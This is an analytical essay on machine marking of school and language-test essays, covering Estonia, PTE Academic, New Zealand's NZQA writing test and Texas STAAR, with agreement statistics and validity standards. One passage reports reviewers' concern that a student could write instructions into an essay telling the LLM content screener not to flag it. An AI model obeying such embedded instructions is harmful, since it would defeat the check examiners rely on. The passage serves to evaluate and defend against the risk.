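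In Estonia, two people mark every essay in the national upper secondary exam without seeing each other's marks. The student gets the average, and a third person marks the essay if the two marks differ by more than 30%. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, report that 5.5% of 7,220 essays needed a third marker in 2023, and 8.5% of 7,672 in 2024. Of the 96 students who appealed in 2024, 60% got a higher score. Double marking doesn't eliminate inconsistency, but it does raise the standard that software has to meet, because the average of two independent marks has a smaller random error than either mark alone. An engine could therefore improve on England's single marking but be worse than Estonia's double marking.

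### When the alternative is a teacher

For some university applicants, the alternative to a test score is their teacher's judgement. In *Teachers' judgement accuracy concerning CEFR levels of prospective university students*, Fleckenstein, Leucht and Köller (2018) asked 73 upper secondary English teachers in Germany to place each student in their class at a CEFR level. The researchers compared these placements with levels estimated from TOEFL ITP, a version of TOEFL that institutions give to their own students.

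The teachers ranked their students roughly correctly but substantially overestimated their levels. A university that requires B2 needs to know whether an applicant has reached that level, and gains little from knowing her class rank. If some teachers overestimate more than others, an applicant's chances depend on which school she attended.

However, the benchmark was itself a test score. The study shows that the teachers' standards differed from the test's, but the gap can be blamed on the teachers only if the conversion from TOEFL ITP scores to CEFR levels is sound. Supporters of automated scores can reasonably cite the result against unmoderated teacher judgements, but it is weaker evidence against trained examiners who share a mark scheme.

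### Whether software would do better

Human inconsistency creates an opening for software without proving that software is more accurate. A lot depends on what the test-maker claims. Williamson takes a list of four possible claims from a 2013 paper by David Williamson, a different researcher who worked on automated essay scoring:

- The software predicts the mark a person would have given, by whatever means.
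- It complements people by measuring some aspects of writing better than they do and other aspects worse.
- It replicates what people do, including their faults.
- It improves on people by keeping the good parts of their judgement and dropping the bad.

The case for letting software decide depends on the last claim, or something close to it. Agreement with human marks supports only the first. A test-maker who reports only agreement has shown that the engine can predict an examiner's mark, but the engine may do so by a method that has little to do with good writing.

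Evidence that human markers are inconsistent also weakens the case for automated scores, because most test-makers train their engines on human marks, test them against human marks, or do both. If those marks are an unreliable measure of history essays, they are also an unreliable standard for judging the software. Bennett and Zhang thought automated scores could be interchangeable with human ones if the human marks had a flawless validity argument and the two sets agreed almost perfectly, but they considered the first condition very unlikely in practice. Test-makers can partly address the problem by having several people mark each essay in the test sample and comparing the software with their average. Averaging removes individual quirks but not any prejudice that all the markers share.

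Karjus and colleagues tested recent OpenAI GPT and Google Gemini models on 1,545 essays from Estonia's spring 2024 trial exams, each marked by two people. They gave the models the official criteria and the essay, but no marked examples. The automated scores were comparable to those of human markers and tended to fall within the range of the human scores. This is encouraging for Estonian, which has about 900,000 native speakers and little training text.

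This result does not show that the models could decide. The more the human raters disagree, the easier it is for a model's score to fall within their range. If one rater gives an essay 12 out of 27 and another gives it 20, nearly any sensible mark will fall within that range. The researchers also kept essays from students who didn't take the trial seriously and handed in only a few words or a title. These essays clearly deserve zero, so including them may have made agreement look better than it would in a real exam. Karjus and colleagues recommend that trained people stay responsible for final scores.

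Even if automated scoring were clearly more accurate, its remaining errors would be of a different kind. David Williamson described the move from human raters to a feature-based engine as trading random error for systematic error. He thought this could be worthwhile if it helped test-makers find and control the sources of error. A prompted LLM may be a worse trade, since its scores can vary between runs and also be consistently too high or too low.

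Many people would not accept more bias in exchange for less random error. Newton (2023), whom Williamson discusses, observes that parents and students tolerate unreliable marking more readily than bias. He argues that this is because societies adopted exams to replace bribery and nepotism as ways of sharing out opportunities. Bias undermines that purpose, but random error does not, because it favours nobody. Supporters of automated scoring can answer that human marking has its own biases, and that it is strange to protect a system that leaves results near the pass mark to chance. In a large cohort, a modest systematic error may also do less total harm than a large random one. But this answer works only if the test-maker has looked hard for systematic error, including differences between groups of students, and knows how large it is.

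### What testing bodies ask for first

Testing organisations have set out the evidence they expect before software marks anything important, and none of them treats a single validation of an engine as enough for all later uses. Bennett and Zhang argue that the evidence has to concern a particular test, its tasks and the people who take it, because an engine may do well on one kind of task and badly on another. An exam board could learn almost nothing about the automated marking of A-level history from Pearson's results on 40-second spoken answers.

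Under the 2025 joint guidelines of the International Test Commission and the Association of Test Publishers, a test-maker should explain why it uses automated marking, document how the engine relates to the construct and detects unusual answers, and plan for errors and disruptions. If the engine needs training, the training sample should represent the test-takers and have the best human marks the programme can produce. The evaluation should cover both overall agreement and the size of disagreements, including outliers. Internal and external experts must also be able to explain and evaluate the method.

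The ETS guidelines from McCaffrey and colleagues go into more detail. Test-makers should build and check the model on separate samples, try it on strange answers, compare its performance across groups and keep monitoring it after launch. If automated scores alone will count, the test-maker needs a validity argument for that use in particular. ETS sets no general pass mark for engines, as noted earlier, but it does give guidance on one statistic, the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE):

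PRMSE = 1 − (average squared gap between the automated mark and the true mark) ÷ (variance of the true marks)

The "true mark" is the average that a very large number of human markers would give, which researchers estimate from essays marked by more than one person. PRMSE is therefore a fairer test of software than agreement with a single examiner, whose quirks no engine should be expected to reproduce. ETS describes a value above 0.95 as very high and gives separate guidance for values below 0.70. If true marks have a standard deviation of 1 mark, a PRMSE of 0.95 means a typical error of 0.22 marks, and 0.70 means 0.55 marks. Whether an error of half a mark is tolerable depends on how much the essay counts and how close the student is to the cut score.

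David Williamson and colleagues (2012) wrote their framework mainly for software that works alongside a human marker. They ask how well automated marks agree with human ones, how far this agreement falls short of that between two human markers, and whether the average marks differ. They would repeat these checks for each relevant group of students. They also ask whether scores carry over to other tasks, whether they relate to independent measures of the same skill, and how automated marking affects the accuracy of decisions. They suggest thresholds for software that checks human marks or contributes to them, and add that stricter ones may be advisable when software is the only marker.

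This fits Bennett and Zhang's rule that an automated score needs more support when it is the only score than when it is used as a check. When the engine is the only marker, David Williamson and colleagues want a much closer match between what it measures and what the test is supposed to measure.

### Accepting an engine that is partly opaque

It is hard to show that modern engines meet that last requirement, because nobody can fully list what a neural network or an LLM measures. Ferrara and Qunbar (2022) propose relaxing it, arguing that AI scoring will be impossible if the field insists on complete transparency and on features that all belong to the construct. They would call scores valid if significant portions of the engine's features are explainable and relevant to the construct, and the scores are at least as accurate as human marking.

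Williamson grants that this standard is attractive because a test-maker could meet it, but asks what "significant portions" and "explainable" mean. Counting features would be a bad measure because a few of them may determine most of the score. A better measure would be how much of the variation in scores the explainable features account for, though the field has not settled on a way to calculate this for AI models.

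Suppose an engine marks essays out of 20, and its marks have a standard deviation of 4. Grammar, vocabulary and organisation account for 80% of the variance. The other 20% comes from features that nobody can interpret and that are uncorrelated with the rest. The total variance is 16, so the uninterpretable part has a variance of 3.2 and a standard deviation of about 1.8 marks. The test-maker could explain most of the variation in marks, but if the pass mark were 10, it could not tell a student who got 9 whether the uninterpretable part had made her fail.

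Ferrara and Qunbar's accuracy condition protects her only on average. An engine might be more accurate than human markers on ordinary essays, much less accurate on unusual ones, and still more accurate overall. A second difficulty, which David Williamson pointed out, is that a formula fitted to human marks tends to give the most weight to features the software measures accurately, and these may be minor ones. Spelling, for example, is easier to measure than the quality of an argument. An engine could therefore satisfy the first condition by relying mainly on spelling and grammar, which are explainable and relevant, while hardly measuring the quality of the argument, which a history teacher cares about most.

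The proposal would be more convincing if it also required the test-maker to show accuracy near the cut score and on unusual answers, and required the explainable portion to cover the important parts of the construct. With those changes, it seems a reasonable standard for an engine that combines chosen features with a neural network. It is hard to apply to a prompted LLM, which has no list of features from which to measure the explainable portion.

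### PTE Academic

Governments, universities and employers already use PTE, a test with automated marking, for study, work and migration, according to Pearson (2026), and there is a version of PTE Academic for British visas. The test has 22 question types and reports an overall score and four skill scores, each from 10 to 90. Pearson trains its marking software on human experts' ratings of spoken and written answers, according to its *Test Taker Score Guide*. In a 2018 presentation, Pearson said its essay marker compares each essay with expert-scored ones and also measures coherence, grammar, style and mechanics.

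For most of the test's history, software did nearly all the marking, and people looked only at anomalous answers. Since 2025, according to Pearson's *PTE changes 2025*, human experts have also marked content on seven question types, including the essay, image description and group discussion summary. If the human and automated marks for an answer differ, a second person decides. Only software marks pronunciation and fluency.

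Under the weights in Pearson's *Scoring Information for Teachers and Partners*, the seven question types in which people mark content carry about 54% of the overall score on an average test. The human share is smaller, because the engine scores the other qualities of each answer. But the human mark can matter more than its weight suggests, since an answer that gets zero for content gets zero for everything. Reading aloud and repeating sentences make up about a quarter of the speaking score, and people do not mark them in the normal process.

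Pearson added people to deal with memorised templates, not because the engine was inaccurate on ordinary answers. *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* (Hughes and Clesham, 2024) describes an industry that teaches test-takers to recite these templates. One template for describing an image consists largely of statements that the speaker can see various colours and numbers, and some test-takers choose the colours and numbers before they have seen the image. In 2022 Pearson introduced software that compared answers with known templates and gave a zero to those above a similarity threshold.

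The validation for essays used 2,000 randomly selected responses. Two people independently judged whether each one relied on a template, and they agreed on 1,530. Among those, the software flagged 16 that both people had cleared. Hughes and Clesham report that on closer inspection all 16 contained large amounts of template text, so they counted none as false positives. For speaking, the two people agreed on 823 of 1,000 responses, and the software flagged none that both had cleared.

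These results are good for the clear cases, but they leave out the 470 essays on which the two people disagreed, where a student might have a grievance. The company also reclassified the 16 flags itself, after seeing what the software had found. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that people would have handled the problem alone. Human markers cannot keep up with all the templates in circulation, and Hughes and Clesham say that templates exist for every high-stakes English test with an essay, whoever marks it.

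Before adding human content marks, Pearson compared speaking scores with and without them for 998 people in a field test and found a correlation of 0.95. Hughes and Clesham infer that honest test-takers' scores would not be affected, but a correlation can't show that, because it would be the same if the new process had taken 3 points from everyone. Markers in the trial also could not see the software's verdict on memorised text, while in live use Hughes and Clesham intended to show it to them as a label such as "Significant evidence of gaming". Markers who had read the label would no longer be independent of the software. Pearson now tells test-takers that the expert sees only their response, so it may have dropped the labels.

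### What Pearson's agreement figures support

Pearson reports a correlation between human and automated scores of 0.88 for writing, from more than 50,000 responses, and 0.96 for speaking, from more than 400,000. In the 2018 presentation, it put PTE's reliability at 0.91 for both skills, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent scores. It gave TOEFL 0.74 for writing and 0.88 for speaking, and IELTS, which people mark, 0.81 to 0.90 for writing and 0.83 to 0.86 for speaking. If those figures were right, PTE was at least as consistent as its human-marked competitors.

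These figures do support the claim that software can make a score depend less on who marks the test. But they are a company's figures about its own product, and the comparison with rivals is old. They also measure consistency, and an engine that measured only speed of speech would be very consistent but a poor judge of English. Pearson's policy is harder to reconcile with the guidelines' demand that outside experts be able to evaluate the method, because Pearson describes its scoring models as proprietary and says that no external parties have access to the algorithms. Outsiders can still study the scores, but they cannot check how much of the construct the engine covers.

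### Duolingo and TOEFL

Duolingo gives software a larger role than Pearson now does, because people check Duolingo's certified test for cheating but software scores it.

ETS used software more cautiously in TOEFL. A 2021 Pearson factsheet listed human marking for the speaking section and a combination of human and automated marking for the two writing tasks. This division of work ended when ETS redesigned the test in 2026. As mentioned earlier, all three companies have an advantage over exam boards because they can spread the cost of validation over years of similar tasks. Their success is therefore a weak argument for extending automated marking to school exams.

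### Does the score predict success at university?

A university wants to know whether an applicant can cope with a course taught in English. The direct test is to compare admitted students' scores with their later results, which measures what researchers call predictive validity. Agreement between automated scores and examiners doesn't answer the question, because examiners might all reward something that matters little in a seminar.

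Such studies are easy to misread. Applicants below the cutoff never enrol, so nobody sees how they would have done, and the admitted students have similar scores. That pushes the correlation down. If r is the correlation among all applicants and u is the spread of scores among admitted students divided by the spread among all applicants, then under standard assumptions the correlation among admitted students is

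r × u ÷ √( 1 − r² + r² × u² )

If the correlation were 0.5 among all applicants, and admitted students' scores were half as spread out as applicants' scores, the study would find a correlation of only 0.28. Grades also depend on subject knowledge, money and health, which no English test measures. So a weak correlation does not by itself discredit a test, and human-marked tests have the same problem. A more informative study would have examiners and the automated system mark the same answers, then compare how well each set of marks predicted later results. If the automated marks predicted them better, supporters would have evidence that automated marking was an improvement, without having to treat examiners' marks as the standard.

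### The vet who failed fluency

In 2017 an Irish vet reportedly failed PTE's spoken fluency section. The case is uncomfortable for supporters of automated scoring because people still do not normally mark that section. If someone who has spoken English all her life can fail fluency, an ordinary listener would suspect a fault in the test before doubting her English.

One failure can't establish an error rate, and human examiners also make decisions that look absurd afterwards. Native speakers can hesitate or speak unnaturally in front of a microphone, and because PTE reports a score and not a pass, whether someone "fails" depends partly on the cutoff an authority sets. Still, the published evidence on fluency was thin at the time. The 2018 presentation reported correlations between human and automated scores of 0.82 for fluency and 0.81 for pronunciation, from a sample of 158. Squaring 0.82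 gives 0.67, so about a third of the variation in the automated fluency scores was not shared with the human ones. Inconsistent human scoring would explain some of that, but the automated scores could still be badly wrong for individual speakers. Pearson could investigate by testing a few hundred native speakers with different accents and publishing how many fell below the common cutoffs.

Karjus and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Leaton Gray and Popov, who found that people who took PTE valued its consistency but questioned whether automated marking could capture a nuanced performance. Pearson's reply stresses impartiality, telling candidates that the software can interpret different accents and has no information about their appearance, and that no human expert will ever score their pronunciation or fluency. This would reassure a candidate who fears a prejudiced examiner, but it would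 do little for one who complains that the software misrecognized her speech. It also assumes that the software treats accents equally, which needs its own evidence.

Pearson does offer a remedy: candidates can pay for a rescore, in which two people independently mark every extended answer and a third settles any disagreement. The new result replaces the old one even if it is lower. Pearson describes this as an entirely human process that covers each quality of an answer, which is hard to reconcile with its promise that people never score fluency. It also says that a score can change because small differences in judgement add up, without the original being wrong, and Ofqual defends its examiners in much the same way.

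## The case for automated marking with human marking near the pass mark

Pearson's rescore brings in human markers after a candidate has complained and paid. A third group in this dispute would bring them in before anyone gets a result. Because human marking is scarce, this group would have software mark every script and people mark the ones where an error could change the outcome. If the pass mark is 20 out of 32, a second opinion on a script with 19 marks may decide whether the student passes, while a second opinion on a script with 31 almost certainly changes nothing.

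Supporters only need to claim that the software's errors are mostly small, because a small error far from the pass mark changes nobody's result. They don't have to believe that software marks better than examiners. This approach also keeps most of the speed of automated marking, and it lets an exam board tell a student who narrowly fails that a person read her work. New Zealand and Texas now run large tests in roughly this way.

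### New Zealand's writing test

New Zealand's main school qualification, the National Certificate of Educational Achievement (NCEA), has a literacy and numeracy requirement. Students who haven't met it get no certificate, whatever else they have passed. According to RNZ's *NCEA hurdle trips up 15,000 students* (2026), about 10,000 students in Year 12 and 5,000 in Year 13 still hadn't met the requirement at the end of 2025. Many students meet it through online tests in reading, writing and maths, which they usually first sit in Year 10. A wrong fail still matters, though it is less final than a lost university place because students can resit.

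The writing test has two tasks, one of about 150 words and one of 250 to 300. Each gets 0 to 4 marks for accuracy (mainly grammar, spelling and punctuation), content, language and structure, which makes 16 marks per task and 32 in all. The New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) first used software to mark the test live in May 2025. The process went like this:

1. Software marked the work of more than 55,000 students and flagged responses on which its confidence was low, for example because they were very short or repetitive.
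2. NZQA picked out the scripts near the boundary between "Achieved" and "Not Achieved" and added all the flagged ones. If only one of a student's two pieces qualified, it included both.
3. A team of 43 experienced markers marked these scripts blind, without seeing the software's marks.
4. Where the two marks differed, the human mark counted.

People marked 20,128 responses this way, which NZQA equates to just over 36% of the students. On each element of the mark scheme, they gave the same mark as the software 64.9% of the time and came within one mark 99.3% of the time. In *Embracing AI in student assessments*, NZQA's chief executive, Klinkum (2025), reported that students got their results 3.5 weeks earlier than the year before, which left more time to prepare for a resit. In a March 2025 email, Klinkum expected no savings in the short to medium term, because connecting the software to existing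 systems cost too much.

The 64.9% applies to a commercial model that NZQA has since replaced. Dong, Darr and Lawes (2026), in *NZCER review of NZQA's internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance*, explain that the commercial model did the live marking in both rounds of 2025, in May and September. NZQA's own model helped only with quality assurance that year, then took over the live marking in May 2026.

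NZQA built its own model by fine-tuning the language model DeBERTa-v3-Large on human-marked scripts, with a separate version for each task. ClearPoint's technical review, *AI Literacy Marking Tool Assessment* (2026), describes two safeguards: scripts go to a person when the model's confidence is low, and a separate LLM screens the content.

### How many scripts to check

Klinkum's email also gives the estimate used to set the size of the human-marked group. In a pilot on about 35,000 responses from September 2024, software and human markers agreed roughly 80% of the time on whether the student had achieved the standard. NZQA then estimated what human marking would add for an expected 50,000 students. The last column below is calculated from NZQA's percentages.

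| Scripts that people mark, starting at the boundary | Estimated agreement with human marking | Results still in disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10,000 |
| 5,000 | 83% | 8,500 |
| 20,000 | 93% | 3,500 |

The first 5,000 checks remove 1,500 disagreements, or 30 for every 100 scripts, and the next 15,000 remove 5,000, or 33 for every 100. If the software's errors were mostly small, checking the scripts closest to the boundary should have removed far more disagreements per script than checking those further away, but it didn't. The 80% figure is rounded, so the difference between 30 and 33 isn't meaningful, but there is no sign of the steep fall that the position predicts. A human marker would still have changed the results of 3,500 of the 30,000 unchecked students, nearly 12%, though in some of those cases the human marker would have been wrong. The estimate is also for the pilot's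 software, not the current model. Even so, it gives some reason to doubt that human marking is pointless away from the pass mark.

The 93% is also easy to misread because the human mark overrides the software's, so every checked script counts as an agreement. An exam marked entirely by people would reach 100% by this method. In the email, Klinkum compared the estimates with three rough measures of how often human markers agree with each other in other New Zealand assessments, which ranged from 75% to 87%. Seah, a New Zealand journalist, quotes a claim that automated marking plus 40% check marking gives agreement "far higher than human-to-human". That claim compares a figure that counts 40% of scripts as agreements by definition with figures based on two people judging the same work. Among the unchecked 30,000, the software would agree with people about 88% of the time, which is close to the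 highest human figure, but these scripts should be easier to decide.

### The review of the 2026 marking

NZQA commissioned the New Zealand Council for Educational Research (NZCER) to examine the first live run of NZQA's own model. In *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review*, Dong and Darr (2026) compared the model's marks with blind human marks on 32,406 responses from May 2026. NZQA had chosen about 16,500 scripts for human marking, about 30% of the total. Of these, about 5,500 carried a low-confidence or safety flag, around 10,000 were near the cut score, and up to 1,000 were scripts the model had given 1s or 4s.

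The table gives averages over four tasks, since students sat different questions in each of two weeks.

| | Exact agreement | Within one mark | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (0–4) | 69.6% | 99.8% | 0.67 |
| Content (0–4) | 82.5% | 99.6% | 0.79 |
| Language (0–4) | 84.3% | 99.9% | 0.81 |
| Structure (0–4) | 81.9% | 99.9% | 0.79 |
| All four elements | 79.6% | 99.8% | 0.76 |
| Total for the task (0–16) | 40.1% | 84.5% | 0.87 |

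Exact agreement halves in the last row because a total is the sum of four marks, any of which can be off by one. QWK rises because a miss of one or two marks on a 17-point scale is small compared with the differences between students. The total matters more for a pass than the separate elements, and the software's total typically differed from the human marker's by 1.2 marks out of 16.

The software is weakest at marking accuracy. In the second task of the first week, human markers gave 2,693 responses 3 marks for accuracy, and the software gave more than half of those (1,509) only 2. Dong and Darr want the next round of training to concentrate on the distinction between a 2 and a 3. The software was also slightly harsh overall, by an average of 0.29 marks per task, down from 0.51 in the September 2025 scripts. A student whose script goes to a human marker can therefore expect roughly half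 a mark more over the two tasks than the software would have given.

The software also distinguishes less between content, language and structure than people do. The correlations between the three marks were 0.61 to 0.63 for human markers and 0.90 to 0.93 for the software's rounded marks, so the software comes close to giving one general mark three times. That may do little harm to a pass/fail decision, but a teacher will learn less from the marks about what a student should work on.

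Large disagreements were rare in this sample. About 254 of the 129,624 comparisons showed a difference of two marks or more on a four-mark element, and 19 of those showed a difference of three or four.

### Results by group

Exact agreement was 80.7% for Māori students and 79.1% for others. It was 79.6% for both Pacific and non-Pacific students, and 80.1% for both boys and girls, although gender was missing for nearly half of the responses. Dong and Darr conclude that the software mostly reproduced the group differences already in human marks and did not add a large new one.

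Their figures support that, although the gaps between groups were slightly wider under the software than under human markers. In all four tasks, Pacific students trailed other students by an extra 0.02 to 0.04 of a mark per element. The gap between Māori and non-Māori students also widened in every task, by less than 0.03. The gap between schools whose students face the fewest and the most socioeconomic barriers widened by up to 0.055. These differences are tiny, and even the largest adds up to less than half a mark out of 32 over both tasks. But they are all in the same direction, which is a reason to keep monitoring them.

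The review's figures for exact agreement by school disadvantage look misplaced. They range from 70% to 74% across the three bands, which cover most of the students, so no result for the rest could raise the average to 79.6%. The group sizes also don't match those given elsewhere for May 2026. The figures fit the September 2025 scripts, where overall agreement was 72.7%, so they probably belong there.

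### What the sample leaves out

Dong and Darr warn against reading any of these figures as an estimate for all responses, because NZQA chose the scripts deliberately. It is hard to say whether this raised or lowered the measured agreement. Low-confidence scripts are difficult to mark, so agreement on the rest could well be higher. But NZQA used the software's marks to find scripts near the cut score, so a script that the software marked badly wrong with high confidence would usually have received a mark away from the cut score and been left out of the sample.

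Their remedy is to have people mark a random sample of 500 to 1,000 scripts as well. That would cost little and give the first representative check of the marking that nobody currently reviews, but it could miss rare, serious errors. If markers found no serious errors in 1,000 random scripts, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the usual upper limit at 95% confidence), or over 100 of the roughly 38,500 students whose scripts only the software marks.

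The review also reports agreement on marks but not on pass/fail results. To assess this position, it would be more useful to know how many results changed between pass and fail because a person reviewed the student's work.

### Texas

The State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) include essays at every grade tested in reading, and an automated engine has marked most written answers since December 2023. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), the agency trains the engine on human-marked answers to trial questions. Before using it on a question, the agency requires it to agree with human scorers as often as they agree with one another. The engine then scores every answer in English and estimates its confidence in each score. People also score at least a quarter of these answers, some to monitor the engine and others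 because its confidence was low or it detected something unusual, such as text copied from the question. The human score replaces the engine's. People score all the answers in Spanish.

A low-confidence answer in Texas is often on the border between two essay scores, which doesn't necessarily put the student on the border between failing and passing. An essay that the engine scored with confidence could leave a student one point short of a pass, and no person would read it unless it was in the monitoring sample.

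Texas took this route because of the scale of its testing. A state law limits multiple-choice questions to 75% of the available points, and in 2024 students wrote about 15.8 million answers, which the agency had to score and report within 21 days. The agency estimated that having people score all of them would cost an additional $15 million to $20 million a year.

### Dallas asks for a second look

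Texas school districts can request a human rescore for $50. The state waives the fee if the score changes, and the score cannot go down. According to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), the Dallas district submitted 5,420 tests in 2025, and 35% came back with higher scores. The year before, it submitted more than 4,600 answers, and roughly 43% gained points. At one high school, 22 of 59 contested tests received higher scores, and seven students who had failed English passed after the rescore.

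The Texas results don't show that the engine gets a third of essays wrong, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose 100 essays have first scores that are neither too harsh nor too generous overall. A second marker, just as good as the first, scores 20 of them higher, 20 lower and 60 the same. If scores can only rise, the official record shows 20 increases and no decreases. If the school sends in only the 40 essays that its teachers think deserved more, and these include 16 of the 20 that the second marker scored higher, the record shows that 40% of contested essays went up, although neither marker was biased. Some of the contested answers in Texas also had a human first score, according to the agency, so the engine can't be responsible for all the changes.

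The agency prefers to compare the increases with all the tests taken. By late July 2025, rescoring had raised nearly 6,200 reading scores out of more than 3 million, or about 0.2%. That isn't an error rate either, because nobody rescored uncontested tests, and a family without much money may not risk $50 on a suspicion that a score is wrong.

The third-grade results are harder to explain. Dallas contested about 450 of those scores and 85% went up, nearly 40% of them by at least 4 points on a 10-point scale. Across the state, about 70% of contested third-grade scores went up. The agency's point that writing scores vary applies to every grade, so it doesn't explain why one grade stood out so much. Something probably went wrong with the marking of that question, though the cause could have been the engine, the scoring guide or the human scores used in training. The agency could test whether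 the engine was at fault by comparing contested answers that the engine had scored first with those that people had scored first. If scores rose equally often in both groups, the agency could rule out the engine.

### The court ruling

Five districts had already sued in August 2024 to stop the state from publishing its A to F school ratings, which depend heavily on STAAR results, and 28 more joined them. They argued, among other things, that automated scoring had made the results unreliable. In *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), the Fifteenth Court of Appeals rejected that argument and dismissed the case in July.

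The ruling supports the engine less than it may seem to. The state called members of its technical advisory committee, including the Harvard professor Andrew Ho, who testified that automated scoring predicts human scores better than a second human would. The districts called administrators who found some results surprising, but no expert in testing. The court held that such doubts could not legally count against expert evidence. It therefore decided that these districts had not made their case, and did not need to measure how often the engine was wrong. Its comment on the rescores was still sensible, because a changed score shows that the engine and a person disagreed but not which of them was right.

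### House Bill 8

The Texas legislature went further than the court. It passed House Bill 8, which is much closer to the position in this section than the complete ban on automated marking of written answers that some members sought. The Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* says the law makes human rescoring automatic for certain reading tests from the 2027–28 school year. ("ECR" is the agency's abbreviation for an essay answer.) The agency started early, with the high school English tests of December 2025. If a student is one point short of the next performance level, a person now rescores the essay without anyone having to ask or pay. In January 2026 the Texas Education Agency (2026) promised districts a report showing the old and new scores side by side, and districts could still request further rescores.

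This removes an unfairness in the old system, in which a borderline student's chance of a second look depended on whether her district was willing to risk $50. It differs from New Zealand's approach in two ways. The band is only one point wide, although rescoring has moved some essays on the test by four points. And as the agency words the rule, it covers only students just short of a level, whereas New Zealand's markers also check those who have just reached the boundary and can take a pass away. Texas will therefore correct some scores near the boundary that the engine set too low, but none that it set too high. Many people would accept that for a child's school test, but it means pass rates will rise slightly for reasons unrelated to how well students write.

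In a larger correction in 2026, about 27,200 students gained credit on their reading tests after an annual review, and nine schools and five districts got better ratings as a result. The Texas Tribune reports that the engine had scored none of the changed answers. They were only a word or a phrase long, and a fixed rule had refused credit to students who, for example, typed "ferst" for "first". The agency found them by having subject experts check answers that didn't fit the rule, whether or not the students were near a cut score.

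### Errors far from the line

Human marking near the pass mark catches small errors better than large ones, because the software's mark determines which scripts a person reads. Suppose the pass mark is 20 out of 32, and people mark every script that the software puts between 17 and 23. Two students both deserve 22. The software gives one of them 19, so a person reads her work and she passes. It gives the other 12, so nobody reads his work and he fails. Among the students the software fails, people are less likely to catch a larger error.

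New Zealand's low-confidence flag is meant to cover such cases, but it will only catch those in which the software detects a problem. Dong and colleagues examined six essays from May 2025 on which NZQA's model differed from the human markers by more than two marks, and found that part of the text had been lost before it reached the model. The model's marks were quite reasonable for the text it received. NZQA has since added checks that it expects to catch missing text. But ClearPoint's *AI Literacy Marking Tool Technical Review Report* (2026) says that in August 2026 staff still had to download students' responses by hand and clean them up before marking, and warns that cleaning could alter the data.

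Dong and Darr point to two other gaps in the off-topic check. They could not tell whether it would flag a student who had copied out the question or the mark scheme, since the copied text would be on topic. And because an LLM does the checking, a student might write instructions into the essay telling it not to raise a flag. Dong and Darr think this is unlikely while students don't know how the check works.

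In 2025, automated marking gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of some 750,000 essays in Massachusetts's state tests, and a teacher noticed. These were less than 0.2% of the essays, so even if every one of those scores was badly wrong, the overall agreement rate would have fallen by less than 0.2 percentage points. Anyone watching only the averages would have missed the fault. The teacher knew what her pupils normally write, information that the monitoring lacked. A random human check can also find such a fault, but only if someone reads the worst disagreements one by one and looks for what they have in common.

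Checking scores near the pass mark can also miss patterns at the top of the scale. In spring 2026, no third-grader in Texas got full credit for the essay, according to ATPE's *TEA releases STAAR results for grades 3-8*, a report from a teachers' association. Either an engine that never awarded top marks or a very hard question would produce that result. A hard question seems more likely here, because people score at least a quarter of the answers and evidently gave no top marks either.

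### Whose mark should count

Both systems let the human mark override the software's. That is easy to explain to parents but may not give the most accurate result. Dong and colleagues measured a QWK of 0.717 between NZQA's model and human markers on the May 2025 scripts, and put typical agreement between two human markers at about 0.6. If that comparison is fair, the override replaces a borderline student's fairly steady mark with one person's opinion, which depends partly on luck, as Ofqual's figures showed for English exams.

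The comparison is imperfect because the 0.6 comes from other writing tests, and because Dong and colleagues assumed, without checking, that the model had not seen the May scripts during training. To settle the matter, NZQA would need two people to mark the same scripts independently. But if the software is as consistent as the comparison suggests, discarding its mark is wasteful. NZQA could combine it with the human mark, as Estonia combines the marks of its two human markers, and a person would still have read the student's script.

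### Pressure to check fewer scripts

Before the first live round, NZQA planned to have people re-mark about 40% of the scripts. People re-marked 36% in May 2025 and about 30% a year later. Because the software's marks agreed closely with human marks, Dong and Darr now suggest that NZQA could consider re-marking fewer scripts near the cut score, or having markers review the software's marks instead of marking blind. NZQA has said it is considering how to act on their recommendations.

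A smaller group could be justified, but agreement on individual marks is the wrong evidence for it. The software and the human marker gave the same total for a task only 40% of the time, and near a cut score one mark can change the result. NZQA would do better to decide how many wrong results it will accept and then work out how wide the band has to be. An easier saving would be to leave out empty scripts, which don't need an experienced marker. In the September 2025 round, 1,360 scripts in the flagged group were empty, around a quarter of that group.

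Giving up blind marking would be the more damaging change. Human marks would no longer be independent of the software's, so agreement could rise without any improvement in the marking. NZQA also retrains its model on a selection of the human-marked scripts. If those marks lean towards the old model's, the new model will partly learn from the old one, and the model's mistakes could become harder to find with each retraining.

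In Texas, by contrast, public distrust led the legislature to require more human marking, although the agency insisted that the engine was sound. Neither place seems to have worked out how many wrong results human marking would prevent before deciding how much of it to use.

The approach also depends on the test having a single pass mark. New Zealand's writing test has one, so most students score well above or below it. On an exam with many grades, each 10 marks wide, checking the three marks on either side of every boundary would mean re-marking about six scripts in ten. English tests for university admission are harder still, because universities set different cutoffs and the test-maker cannot tell which scripts are close to the relevant one unless it knows where a student will apply.

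## How often an estimate puts a student on the wrong side of the line

The number of students near a cut score affects how many scripts people would have to check. Together with the size of the marking errors, it also determines how many students get the wrong result. Average agreement is a poor guide to how many wrong results there will be, as the three invented engines showed.

### A worked example

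Suppose a writing task has 16 marks and a pass mark of 8, and treat the human mark as correct. The automated mark is the human mark plus a random error, which follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.2 marks, close to the typical difference in New Zealand. The software then rounds to a whole mark, so a student fails if the unrounded mark is below 7.5. For a student whose human mark is h, the chance of failing is

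Φ( (7.5 − h) ÷ 1.2 )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

| Human mark | Human result | Chance that the software gives the opposite result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Fail | 2% |
| 6 | Fail | 11% |
| 7 | Fail | 34% |
| 8 | Pass | 34% |
| 9 | Pass | 11% |
| 10 | Pass | 2% |
| 12 | Pass | Less than 0.01% |

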